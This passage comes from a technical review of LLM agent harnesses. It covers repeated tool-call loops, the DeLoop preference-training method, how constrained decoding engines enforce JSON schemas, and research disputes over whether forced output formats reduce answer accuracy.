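Random sampling didn't prevent these loops. At a temperature of 0.7, the loop rate was 63.3%, higher than with greedy decoding, although the agent solved slightly more tasks. Dong and colleagues found that sampling at a similar temperature often helped a model stop repeating code. An agent may be different because each step gives it another chance to return to the same call.

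### When deleting a record helps and when it hurts

A summary changes many things at once, so Chen and colleagues also tested removing a single record. They took 300 points where Qwen3-8B was about to act after a summary, and deleted only the last completed call and its result. The model immediately repeated that call in 3.3% of samples with the record in place and 48.8% without it.

This appears to contradict Gumaan's probe, in which deleting a failed call's text made small models much less likely to repeat it. Another test by Chen and colleagues helps explain the difference. They took 150 points where Qwen3-8B had looped and 80 where repeating a call was reasonable because an earlier repeat had returned something new. They measured how often the model, sampled at a temperature of 0.7, made the call with different versions of the history.

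| What the context contains | Calls that were loops | Calls worth retrying |
|---|---|---|
| The history before the call was first made | 73.7% | 68.4% |
| The same, plus a note that the agent planned the call but didn't make it | 73.9% | 66.7% |
| The same, with the note also giving the result | 29.0% | 20.6% |
| The history up to just after the call | 4.9% | 5.6% |
| The full history up to the later decision | 16.5% | 51.7% |
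| The full history without the record of the call | 53.3% | 64.8% |

The top row explains most of the conflict. These calls were the model's usual choice before it had made any of them, so when the harness deletes the record, the model is back in much the same position and tends to choose the same call. The broken calls in Gumaan's probe, by contrast, were unlikely until they appeared in the context.

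The condition can be written down. Let $p_0$ be the probability of a call when the context has no record of it, and $p_1$ the probability when it does. Deleting the record reduces repetition only if

$$p_0 < p_1$$

Gumaan's probe met this condition, so deletion helped. At Chen and colleagues' looping points, $p_0$ was 0.74 and $p_1$ was 0.17, so deletion hurt. Deletion will usually also hurt when an agent chooses its own calls. This fits Gumaan's free runs, where clean restarts raised exact repeats from 31% to 80%.

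This explanation is an inference, because the two studies also differ in other ways. Gumaan's models have at most 1.7 billion parameters, and Qwen3-8B may make better use of the record. Gumaan's calls had all failed, whereas many of the CodeGym calls had worked. The best evidence from comparisons within the same models is Gumaan's exploratory analysis of board games, where recording a failed move raised the probability of unlikely moves and lowered that of likely ones.

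The full record also helped the model tell useless repeats from useful ones. With it, the model repeated 16.5% of calls that were loops and 51.7% of calls worth retrying. A note that only stated the result reduced both kinds of repeat about equally. An agent waiting for a file to finish uploading would need to make this distinction.

The exact text of the record seems to matter less for this model. In a related test at 150 other looping points, Qwen3-8B repeated the call in 15.3% of samples with the original record, 17.6% with a one-line statement of the call and its result, and 43.3% with neither. Putting the statement inside the summary worked about as well, at 16.5%. Given these results, it is surprising that summaries with lists of past actions did so little over whole runs. The model may leave calls out when it writes the summary itself, or fail to find the right entry in a long list.

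A small chance of repetition at each step also adds up over a run. An agent with a 3.3% chance of repeating itself at each of 12 steps would do so at least once in about a third of its runs, which is close to the loop rate with the full history.

These results suggest that a harness should remove text that makes a violation more likely but keep a record of what the agent has done. For the office agent, the harness could replace the failed call with "march.pdf does not exist". The evidence for keeping a record is strong. It includes the deletion tests and Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that a note about a past error helped a new model more than a history rewritten to hide it. The evidence for removing the call's text comes mainly from very small models, and Qwen3-8B did no better with a restatement than with the original. Nobody appears to have tested the combination over whole runs with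 a recent large model.

Old format violations are probably safer to remove, since a format rule doesn't depend on history. A harness could strip the sentence the office agent wrote before its JSON object and keep the call. This too is an inference, from Camassa and Shiller's finding that contrary replies weaken an instruction.

### Training an agent on its own loops

Better summaries didn't solve the problem, so Chen and colleagues changed the model. Their training method, DeLoop, takes its examples from the agent's own runs. In one run, Qwen3-8B had to count groups of online servers on a grid. It searched for an unvisited server three times and got the same one each time, because it hadn't marked that server as visited. It marked the server later in the run.

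DeLoop pairs the repeated search, as the worse action, with the later marking, as the better one, and gives both the history just before the repeated search. A program finds these pairs by comparing calls and results, so nobody has to label them or know whether the run succeeded. About 83% of the 8,000 pairs for Qwen3-8B came from runs that failed.

The model then trains on the pairs with direct preference optimisation, which minimises

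$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right)$$

Here $x$ is the history, $y^+$ the better action and $y^-$ the repeated one. The model in training assigns probabilities $\pi_\theta$, the original model assigns $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ is a constant set to 0.05. The loss falls when the better action gains probability relative to the repeated one, compared with the original model. Training worked mostly by making the repeated action less likely. The repeated action's average log-probability fell from −40.6 to −132.6, while the better action's fell only from −44.0 to −51.1.

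The table shows the results with histories summarised at 4,096 tokens. Each model trained on pairs from its own runs.

| Model | Loop rate, before and after | Task success, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3%, 6.1% | 25.1%, 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9%, 12.3% | 45.1%, 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5%, 12.9% | 37.7%, 44.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.7%, 26.0% | 49.7%, 55.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.7%, 2.0% | 17.8%, 19.4% |

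The two larger Qwen3 models regained most of the success they had lost to summarising. Qwen3-8B hardly gained any, even though its loops almost disappeared. Adding pairs from other environments raised its success rate to 30.3%, with a loop rate of 10.1%.

The worse action in each pair matters as well as the better one. Qwen3-8B still had a loop rate of 37.7% after being trained only to imitate the better actions. Training on random pairs of actions from the same runs didn't help at all.

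Part of Qwen3-8B's improvement comes from stopping sooner. Training cut its average run from 15 steps to fewer than five, and a short run has fewer chances to loop. At points where the original model had looped, the trained model submitted a final answer 24.0% of the time, compared with 3.6% before training. But the trained model also looped less in runs of similar length. Among runs of 11 to 20 steps, the loop rate fell from 69.1% to 29.2%. Stopping early didn't reduce the number of tasks solved on the 164 tasks where the trained model usually answered within four steps, since both versions solved 30.1% of them.

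Training also made the agent less dependent on its records. When the record of a call was deleted at a looping point, the model repeated the call in 20.7% of samples, down from 53.3% before training. It also became somewhat more reluctant to make useful repeats. With the record in place, it repeated 36.1% of the calls that were worth retrying, down from 51.7%.

The benefits carried over unevenly to other tasks. The version of Qwen3-8B trained on several environments looped in 1.2% of runs on a web-research benchmark, down from 22.4%, with the same accuracy. In AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9%, but task success also fell, from 7.0% to 5.8%. In ScienceWorld, a text-based game of school science experiments, it still looped in 83.5% of runs.

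## How constrained decoding enforces a format

Constrained decoding can make format violations impossible because software checks each possible token against the format before the model writes it. Rewording instructions, editing the context and training the model can only make violations less frequent. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer constrained decoding as part of a feature called structured output.

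### Four ways to get valid JSON

An operator who wants only JSON objects can ask for them, check each reply and retry if it fails, train the model on the format, or block invalid tokens as the model writes.

Asking a model to follow a format works well for simple formats but badly for complicated ones. In *JSONSchemaBench* (2025), Geng, Cooper and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B a schema and two worked examples and asked it for a matching object. The output was valid for 90% of schemas from tool calls, but for only 13% of schemas from GitHub with 100 to 500 fields. Larger models fail too. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, on turning PDF documents into JSON records. Only 51% of 210 attempts produced a valid record. In 31 of the failures, the model had left a comma before a closing brace, which strict JSON forbids.

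A harness can also parse each reply and retry until one is valid. If each attempt is independently valid with probability $v$, this takes $1/v$ attempts on average, but as *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out, there is no upper limit. Under greedy decoding, a plain retry fails the same way every time, like the clean restarts in Gumaan's runs. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) lists one-shot accuracy and final accuracy, which presumably allows for retries, on four kinds of record. With plain JSON, accuracy on company records rose from 18.6% one-shot to 43.8% final, while accuracy on the other three kinds didn't change.

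Training makes valid tokens more likely but leaves some probability on invalid ones. *ClaimDB* (2026) reports that some leading agent frameworks imitate structured output with a prompt that tells the model to give its final answer through a particular tool, even when constrained decoding is available.

Only constrained decoding guarantees that the model never writes an invalid token. Checking replies guarantees only that the harness never passes on an invalid one, and it may leave the harness with no reply to pass on.

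### From a schema to a set of allowed tokens

An engine, the software that enforces the schema, first converts it into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid text. A grammar for the office agent could look like this:

```
call   → open | search | wait
open   → {"tool": "open", "file": STRING, "page": INTEGER}
search → {"tool": "search", "query": STRING}
wait   → {"tool": "wait", "seconds": INTEGER}
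```

The engine then turns the grammar into a state machine. Each state represents a point the output can reach and determines what may come next.

| Output so far | What may come next |
|---|---|
| Nothing | `{` |
| `{"tool": "` | `open`, `search` or `wait` |
| `{"tool": "open", "file": "` | Any text, or a closing quotation mark |
| `{"tool": "open", "file": "march.pdf", "page": ` | A digit or a minus sign |
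| A complete object | Only the token that ends the reply |

A fixed list of states is enough for this grammar, but not for a format that allows lists inside lists to any depth, because the machine has to track how many brackets are still open. Engines handle this with a pushdown automaton, which is a state machine with a stack. It adds an entry to the stack for each opening bracket, removes one for each closing bracket, and lets the reply end only when the stack is empty.

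Geng and colleagues describe the procedure as a loop. The engine updates its state with the last token and works out which tokens are valid next, a set called the mask. The model computes its scores as usual. *XGrammar-2* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how the software then sets the score of every blocked token to minus infinity before converting the scores into probabilities. This makes the probability of each blocked token exactly zero. The software picks one of the allowed tokens, and the loop repeats until it picks the token that ends the reply.

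In symbols, if the model gives token $x$ the probability $p(x)$ and $V$ is the set of allowed tokens, the new probability is

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{t \in V} p(t)} \quad \text{for } x \in V, \qquad q(x) = 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Suppose the office agent's first token is "Sure" with probability 0.5, `{` with probability 0.3 and a code fence (the marks that open a block of code) with probability 0.2. Greedy decoding would pick "Sure" and break the format. The mask blocks "Sure" and the code fence, and dividing by the remaining total raises the probability of `{` from 0.3 to 0.3/0.3 = 1.

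The mask often leaves several tokens to choose from. If the next token after `{"tool": "` is `open` with probability 0.6, `search` with 0.2 and `delete` with 0.2, the mask removes `delete` because it isn't a tool. The probability of `open` then rises to 0.75 and that of `search` to 0.25, so `open` is still three times as likely as `search`.

This grammar would have prevented the sentence that the office agent wrote before its JSON object at step 3. Like any fixed schema, it would still have allowed the repeated call at step 2. The grammar also fixes the order of the fields, as Anthropic's *Structured outputs* feature does, so the agent could not have swapped `page` and `file`, and the repeat would have been exact. The agent's exact repeat rate would have risen from zero of two failed calls to one of two.

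### Tokens that don't match the grammar

A grammar describes characters, but a model generates tokens, and token boundaries rarely match the boundaries in the grammar. A token can cover only part of a word in the grammar or span several words. Many vocabularies have a single token for `{"`, which the mask would also allow at the office agent's first step. A token such as `"}` closes both a string and an object.

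Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Parser Already Knows*, give an example from a small formal language with operators called `bvand`, `bvlshr` and `bvor`. Suppose the model has written `b` and then `v` as separate tokens. The engine's parser, which follows the grammar, moves on only after a complete operator, so it is still where it was before the `b`. The engine's lexer tracks the unfinished word character by character. It allows a token that starts with `a`, `l` or `o` next, and blocks one that starts with `x`.

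An engine therefore has to test the whole vocabulary, often more than 100,000 tokens, against the current state each time the model writes a token. Doing this naively would slow the model down a lot, so engines take shortcuts.

Outlines compiles the whole grammar into a state machine beforehand and computes the mask for each state. In Geng and colleagues' tests, this took a median of 3.5 to 8 seconds per schema on the five sets of schemas they compared most closely. XGrammar also works in advance, but it sorts the vocabulary into three groups for each state: tokens that are always valid, tokens that are never valid, and tokens whose validity depends on the stack. For example, the token `}}` is valid only if at least two objects are open. During generation, XGrammar checks only the third group, which is small. Its compilation took 0.1 to 0.3 seconds.

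Guidance's engine, a library called llguidance, computes each mask as the model writes and does almost nothing in advance. It can also insert text without running the model when the grammar permits only one continuation. Once the office agent has written `{"tool": "open"`, for example, only `, "file": "` can come next, so the engine can add those characters itself. With Llama-3.1-8B and tool-call schemas, Guidance needed 6.4 milliseconds per output token, compared with 15.4 for the unconstrained model and about 30 for Outlines.

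Computing masks in advance is less useful for agents, because the set of tools can change with every request. *XGrammar-2* therefore computes masks only for the states that the output reaches, and reuses masks for parts that grammars share. Li and colleagues report that it compiles tool-call grammars more than six times as fast as earlier engines.

*XGrammar-2* can also switch the constraint on partway through a reply. The model writes freely until it produces a tag such as `<function=get_weather>`. The engine then applies the grammar for that tool's arguments until they are complete. With this setup, the office agent could still have written "Let me look for it" at step 3. The call would have been valid, but the reply would have broken the rule to send only a JSON object. To enforce that rule, an operator has to constrain the whole reply.

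### How masking changes the odds

A mask checks whether the text so far can still become valid, but not how likely the model is to finish it validly. For example, if a model would produce valid output 10% of the time after starting with "a" and 90% of the time after starting with "b", the mask allows both.

| | Starts with a | Starts with b |
|---|---|---|
| Model's probability for the first token | 0.6 | 0.4 |
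| Share of continuations that are valid | 10% | 90% |
| Probability of a valid output with this start | 0.06 | 0.36 |
| Share of outputs after discarding invalid ones | 14.3% | 85.7% |
| Share of outputs with masking | 60% | 40% |

Suppose a model starts its output with the token a 60% of the time and b 40% of the time, and that 10% of the outputs starting with a are valid, compared with 90% of those starting with b. If a harness lets the model write freely and discards the invalid outputs, 14.3% of the remaining outputs start with a (0.06 / 0.42). A mask allows both first tokens because both can lead to a valid output, so the model still picks a 60% of the time. The mask then restricts it to the few valid continuations. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) says the algorithm "commits to a given prefix", even if most of what the model would write after it is wrong.

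The effect can be much larger. Özgü and colleagues use a grammar for strings of five binary digits in which a string that starts with 0 must be 00000, while one that starts with 1 can continue in any way, which leaves 17 valid strings. If the model assigns every string the same probability, 00000 should make up 1/17 of the valid outputs, but masking produces it half the time.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give the general formula. If $Z_t$ is the total probability that the model assigned to the allowed tokens at step $t$, a valid output $y$ of $T$ tokens has the probability

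$$P_{\text{mask}}(y) = \frac{P(y)}{Z_1 Z_2 \cdots Z_T}$$

No $Z_t$ is greater than 1, so masking never makes a valid output less likely, but it raises the probability of some valid outputs much more than others. In the example, those starting with *a* go from 0.06 to 0.6, while those starting with *b* go from 0.36 to 0.4. The outputs that gain most are those where the model gave the most probability to tokens that break the format. *AdapTrack* (2025) derives the same distortion as a ratio between two valid outputs.

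The distortion is therefore small for a model that already keeps the format nearly all the time, since each $Z_t$ is then close to 1. It is likely to be larger for weak models and unusual formats. The distortion may or may not make answers less accurate.

The ideal correction multiplies each token's probability by the chance that the model would go on to produce valid output after it. In the example, that gives 0.6 × 0.1 for a and 0.4 × 0.9 for b, which restores the right proportions. Computing that chance exactly is impractical because it requires summing over every possible continuation, so the available methods approximate it or avoid computing it, with some drawbacks.

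Discarding invalid outputs gives the right distribution but requires extra attempts. The ASAp method records dead ends and makes them less likely in later samples. Özgü and colleagues tested it on 14 small grammars with Mistral-7B, capped at 100 samples for each. It took 16.6 seconds per output, compared with 3.0 for plain masking, and came closer to the right distribution than plain masking on only three of the grammars. On a full grammar for SQL, the database query language, a single output took about 84 minutes. Two related methods were also slow. CARS rejected 44–62% of its attempts, and a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which improves an output through repeated random changes, took 2.4 to 20 times as long per valid output as Özgü and colleagues' own method.

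That method, SHIM, estimates the correction beforehand. For each grammar, the language model writes 1,000 outputs without a mask, and a small statistical model learns how often they are valid from each state of the parser and lexer. Fitting the small model takes at most five minutes. In its simpler full version, SHIM came closer to the right distribution than masking on 12 of the 14 grammars and took 2.5 seconds per output. Results on SQL were less consistent, improving on three of four queries. Because each grammar needs its own setup, SHIM suits an operator who uses the same schema many times.

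Another option is to train the model with the mask on. *GrammarRL* (2026) has the model generate outputs under the grammar and uses reinforcement learning to favour those that score well, so the model learns to choose well among the tokens the mask allows.

### What the providers guarantee

The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *OpenAI*, a blog post on the August 2024 launch of structured output, recalled that neither of OpenAI's earlier methods for requesting JSON guaranteed valid JSON, although tools for open-weight models already did. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* reported that gpt-4o-2024-08-06 with the new feature matched the schema in 100% of its tests, while gpt-4-0613 scored less than 40%. The newer model had also been trained on complicated schemas, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of masking alone.

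Model providers make a similar promise today. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* guide says replies will always match the schema, so developers don't need to check the format or retry. It recommends the feature over the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not the right fields. Google's *Structured outputs* page makes the same promise for Gemini. Anthropic offers one setting for the whole reply and another for tool calls. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* says the tool-call setting ensures that the tool's name is always valid and the arguments follow the schema, but its ready-made tools for operating a computer or a browser don't accept the setting.

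OpenAI and Anthropic both list exceptions to these guarantees. A reply can be cut off at the output limit, because a mask ensures only that the text so far can still become valid, not that the model finishes in time. For example, a reply that stops at `{"tool": "open", "file": "inv-` follows the grammar so far but is incomplete JSON that a standard parser will reject. A refusal on safety grounds also overrides the schema. With Anthropic's models, a refusal has the same status code as a successful reply, so a harness has to check the stop-reason field. A schema with a field for the model's step-by-step reasoning can itself trigger a refusal.

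Anthropic also warns that fixed values may come back with different capitalization. If the schema allows "Conversation topic 3", the model may return "Conversation Topic 3" without an error. A harness that requires an exact match will reject the reply.

A larger gap comes from schema features that the engine can't enforce. Anthropic doesn't support minimum and maximum values, limits on text length, or schemas that refer to themselves. The office agent's operator might want page numbers to be at least 1. Anthropic's Python library can remove that limit from the schema, add it to the field's description as plain text, and check the reply afterwards. The model could still write `"page": 0`, so the operator has to rely on the description and the check for this rule.

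Providers also limit schema complexity. A request to Anthropic can include at most 20 strict tools, 24 optional fields and 16 fields that accept more than one type. Anthropic also rejects any schema that takes more than 180 seconds to compile. Google warns that it may reject very large or deeply nested schemas but doesn't give a threshold, as a developer complained in a post on Google's forum, *Please document allowed schema complexity*.

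A model can also repeat valid output. In *Issue with Structured Outputs*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a developer reports that an assistant for taking pizza orders returned the same JSON object several times in a row instead of once, which the parser couldn't read. Neither lowering the temperature to 0.2 nor switching from gpt-4o-mini to gpt-5-mini helped. This is a single report with no confirmed cause. A mask for one object should allow the model only to end its reply once that object is complete, so the fault is probably in how the service applied the schema.

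Repetition inside an object is easier to explain. If the schema allows a list of any length, another copy of the last item is always valid, and each copy makes the next more likely through the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that this kind of endless repetition occurs under constrained decoding in general, including with JSON schemas, and is more common with smaller models. A maximum list length would limit the repetition, but Anthropic's engine doesn't support one.

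### How many schemas the engines can handle

Geng and colleagues' benchmark from January 2025, which contains 9,558 schemas from real software, is still the broadest comparison of engines. They counted a schema as covered if the engine accepted it and the model's output then passed a separate check. The open-source engines all ran Llama-3.2-1B, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

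| Engine | Tool calls | GitHub, 10–30 fields | GitHub, 30–100 fields | GitHub, 100–500 fields |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (asking only) | 90% | 65% | 38% | 13% |
| Guidance | 96% | 86% | 69% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 95% | 75% | 57% | 39% |
| XGrammar | 93% | 79% | 52% | 28% |
| Outlines | 95% | 59% | 29% | 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 29% | 12% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 7% | under 1% | under 1% |

Constrained decoding worked much better than prompting alone on complicated schemas, but even the best engine covered fewer than half of the largest schemas. Outlines did worse than using no engine on the three GitHub sets, mainly because it often exceeded the 40-second time limit. OpenAI and Google rejected most of the GitHub schemas. When OpenAI accepted a schema, the output was valid 92–100% of the time in these four sets.

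An engine can also accept a schema and enforce it wrongly. Geng and colleagues ran the open-source engines on a standard test suite that covers 45 categories of schema features. XGrammar let through at least one invalid object in 38 categories, and Guidance did so in one. But Guidance failed to compile at least one schema in 25 categories, compared with three for XGrammar. When an engine enforces only part of a schema, the rest is left to the model, which may be fine if the operator knows about it. The benchmark comes from the project that develops Guidance, so an independent check of the ranking would be useful. The engines have also changed since, and nobody appears to have published a newer comparison of this breadth.

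A smaller test from February 2026 suggests that commercial services still had trouble with large schemas. When *ExtractBench* repeated its 210 attempts with the providers' structured output, the share of valid records fell from 51% with prompting alone to 37%. All three providers rejected the résumé schema, which accounts for 26 of the net loss of 30 valid records. On research papers, GPT-5 produced no valid records with prompting alone but got 32% of the fields right with structured output. The two Claude models went from seven valid records to none. On company financial reports, whose schema has 369 fields, no model produced a valid record either way.

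These tests used Claude 4.5, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models, and the providers may have relaxed their limits since. Most engines should handle the office agent's schema, which is much simpler, with three tools and at most three fields each. If a schema has dozens of fields, an operator should check that the provider accepts it before designing an agent around it.

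## Whether a forced format makes answers worse

An output that matches its schema can still be wrong, like the office agent's call to open march.pdf. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether forcing a format makes such errors more common. This matters to operators because a harness can detect an invalid output and retry, but it will usually execute a valid output that is wrong.

### The dispute in 2024

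The dispute began with *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared free text with JSON and two similar formats. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.6% of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, in free text. It solved 49.3% when the prompt asked for JSON with given fields, and 29.9% in JSON mode, the older API setting for valid JSON. When asked to join the last letters of four names, it got 56.7% right in free text and 1.8% in JSON mode.

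The order of the fields explains much of that last result. In JSON mode, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it answered before it had done any reasoning. JSON often helped with classification, which needs less reasoning. Gemini 1.5 Flash chose the right diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases 41.6% of the time in free text and 84.9% in JSON mode. When Tam and colleagues tried OpenAI's newer schema feature with GPT-4o-mini, accuracy on three reasoning tasks stayed within three points of free text and was higher on one.

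The company .txt, which makes the Outlines engine, replied that the comparison was unfair. In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt pointed out that the free-text prompts described the expected reply, while the only description in a JSON-mode prompt for the letters task was "You must use the tool". That prompt didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt wrote a prompt that explained the JSON format and gave an example, then ran Llama-3-8B on it with and without a mask. Accuracy on the letters task was 77% with the mask and 73% without. Accuracy was also higher with the mask on the other two tasks, by one and three points. On the 150 letters questions, four points is about six answers, so this is better evidence that masking did no harm than that it helped.

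The scoring method made a larger difference. Kurt extracted the answers in different ways from one set of free-text replies that Tam and colleagues had recorded from Llama-3-8B. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict text pattern, 57% with the language model that Tam and colleagues had used as a parser, and 61% with a looser text pattern.

The dispute continued after the reply. A rerun with Gemini, *The good, the bad, and the ugly of Gemini's structured outputs*, found 97% accuracy in free text and 86% with a JSON schema on a task about tracking shuffled objects. The abstract of a 2025 PyData talk, *Let Me Structure Freely?*, also describes field order as a common cause of poor structured output in Khan Academy's AI tutor.

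### More valid outputs and fewer right answers

*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) measured output validity and answer accuracy separately. Three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters each answered 1,000 short artificial problems, such as two-step sums and questions about who holds a key after two swaps. In one run the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced a schema with only an answer field. With the mask, validity rose from 61.5% to 100%, while answer accuracy fell from 19.7% to 11.0%.

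Ray's rates can be broken down into four outcomes.

| Outcome | JSON requested in the prompt | Schema enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 12.0% | 11.0% |
| Valid but wrong | 49.5% | 88.9% |
| Invalid, with the right answer | 7.7% | about 0% |
| Invalid and wrong | 30.8% | about 0% |

A harness that rejects invalid outputs could have used 12.0% of the answers without the mask and 11.0% with it, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the accuracy lost with the mask came from answers that such a harness would have rejected. On the arithmetic problems, the models gave the right answer 32.2% of the time without the mask, but gave it in valid JSON only 3.3% of the time. With the mask, they gave a right answer in valid JSON 5.3% of the time. Ray doesn't print the malformed outputs, but they may have included working that the answer-only schema didn't allow.

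So the mask hardly changed the number of usable answers, but it hid the failures. A harness could have detected and retried the 38.5% of outputs that were faulty without the mask, whereas with the mask it would have detected no errors and acted on a wrong answer 89% of the time.

The effect also varied widely between models. The share of usable answers fell by 6.1 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 12.6 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, but rose by about 16 in SmolLM2-1.7B, which often failed to write valid JSON without help. In a separate run with Qwen2.5-3B, the share fell from 39.0% to 23.7%. These models are small and old, and they did badly on most of the problems even without a mask.

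### A proof that masking alone does no harm

In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues argued that masking itself can't reduce accuracy if the comparison is fair. They distinguish constraints on format, validity and reasoning. A format constraint might require a JSON object with an answer field. A validity constraint also rules out impossible answers, such as a word where the question asks for a number. A reasoning constraint controls how the model works towards the answer, for example by making it begin with "Let's think step by step".

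The proof applies the masking formula given earlier to the correct answer. Masking divides a valid output's probability by a product no greater than 1, so the correct answer can't become less likely. Its probability rises if the model assigned any probability to a blocked token at any step of that answer, and otherwise stays the same.

The result holds only if the prompt and the reasoning are the same in both runs, the schema allows the correct answer, and the scorer accepts only answers that fit the schema. Without the last condition, a mask can block a reply that the scorer would have accepted.

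A similar rule holds for greedy decoding. Banerjee, Suresh and colleagues (2025) note in *CRANE* that a sound mask doesn't change an output that already fits the grammar, so a correct answer in the right format stays correct.

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula and uses it to explain why masking does damage. Masking doesn't raise the probability of all valid outputs equally, so the model can end up favouring wrong ones. Both readings of the formula are correct. In the earlier example of a model that starts its output with a or b, suppose the valid outputs starting with b are right and those starting with a are wrong.

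| Outcome | No mask | Mask | Retry until valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid and right | 36% | 40% | 86% |
| Valid but wrong | 6% | 60% | 14% |
| Invalid | 58% | 0% | 0% |

Masking raises accuracy from 36% to 40%, as the proof requires, though it also makes valid but wrong outputs ten times as common. Retrying until the output is valid would raise accuracy to 86% and take about 2.4 attempts on average. The proof therefore doesn't rule out the rise in valid but wrong outputs that Ray found, or show that masking is the best way to get a valid answer.

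### What the constraints gained in practice

Nguyen and colleagues tested eleven open-weight models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, although the largest, Qwen3-32B, only extracted answers from other models' reasoning. The table shows accuracy at joining the last letters of four names, with the same prompt across each row.

| Model and where it reasons | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
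|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, free text | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, free text | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, inside JSON | 75.6% | 75.6% | 79.6% |
| Gemma2-9B, inside JSON | 0% | 35.8% | 43.8% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, inside JSON | 23.1% | 86.7% | 88.9% |

The format constraint made a big difference to models that ignored the format and none to models that already kept it. The validity constraint, which required exactly four letters, helped more consistently. In one case, a model correctly listed the last letters as o, y, a and a, then answered "oya". With the constraint, it answered "oyaa".

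Reasoning constraints had mixed effects. Making the model start with "Let's think step by step" raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.8% to 77.7%, but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a 2026 maths competition from 62.2% to 55.6%.

Some of the largest gains from masking depend on strict scoring. Nguyen and colleagues counted a reply as a failure if the model wrapped its JSON in a code fence, because neither the prompt nor the schema allowed one. Many harnesses strip the fence and read the object anyway, so masking would help them less. If a harness accepts fences but its grammar forbids them, the proof no longer applies.

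### An unexplained loss in a calendar test

Another of Ray's results is harder to reconcile with the proof. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn 200 meeting requests into tool calls with a date, start time, duration, attendee and topic. Every call was valid with and without the mask, but the share with the right arguments fell from 91.5% without it to 48.0% with it. All 104 failures under the mask had the wrong duration, and 102 had no other error. In one, a 30-minute meeting was entered as 180 minutes.

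If both runs used the same prompt and greedy decoding, a correct mask couldn't have made correct calls much rarer. The unmasked calls all fitted the schema, so the mask would have had nothing to block, and the two runs would have been identical. With random sampling, individual calls could differ, but correct ones still shouldn't have become much rarer. Something other than the schema must have changed between the runs.

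The masked and unmasked runs may have used different prompts. The one template Ray prints asks for JSON and names the tool but not its arguments. The schema requires six exact argument names, including `start_time` and `duration_minutes`, and forbids any others. A model with 1.5 billion parameters is unlikely to have guessed all six in all 200 calls, so the unmasked run probably had a fuller prompt than the one in the paper. If the masked run didn't, the comparison didn't test masking alone.

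The grammar may also have been stricter than the validator, for example by allowing only one field order or one style of spacing. The model would then have written the duration after text it wouldn't have produced without the grammar. The paper doesn't report the field order, the spacing or the sampling settings.

The engine could also be faulty. A method described by .txt works out which of two engines is right when they disagree about whether a schema allows a token, such as a slash in a date. Ray repeated the main test on a second engine and got similar results for the Qwen models but not for SmolLM2. The calendar test has not been repeated on a second engine.

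The paper doesn't contain enough detail to choose between these explanations. Running the 200 unmasked calls through the grammar token by token would show whether the grammar would have blocked any of them. The main test has a similar unexplained drop on a smaller scale. In the problems about swapped objects, 98.7% of outputs were valid without a mask, yet usable answers fell from 29.0% without a mask to 16.5% with one.

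Ray also reports 91.5% accuracy for "delayed packaging" in the calendar test, but this run only rewrote the unmasked calls as JSON, so it isn't separate evidence for reasoning first and formatting later. It does suggest a cautious approach for operators whose model nearly always writes valid calls, in which the harness lets the model write freely, checks each call, and turns on the mask only when a call fails.

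### The cost of asking for a format

Asking for a format might make answers worse even if masking does not. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two effects by running the same prompts with and without a mask. It tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on maths, science and logic questions, with answers requested in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX.

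| Condition | Accuracy | Outputs in the right format |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Format requested in the prompt | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The request lowered the score by 4.2 points, and the mask lowered it by a further 1.6. The second loss doesn't contradict the proof, because Lee and colleagues gave credit for a right answer whether or not its format was valid, so repairing the format couldn't raise the score. Nguyen and colleagues gave no credit for answers they couldn't parse, which is why masking looks better in their results. Their results are more relevant to an operator whose harness rejects invalid outputs, and Lee and colleagues' are more relevant to one whose parser tolerates format errors.

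Asking for a format may make answers worse because it shortens the model's working. When Lee and colleagues compared replies to the same questions, 71% of the formatted replies were shorter than the free-text ones. Models were most likely to turn a right answer into a wrong one when the length changed a lot in either direction, and this pattern was nearly the same with and without a mask.

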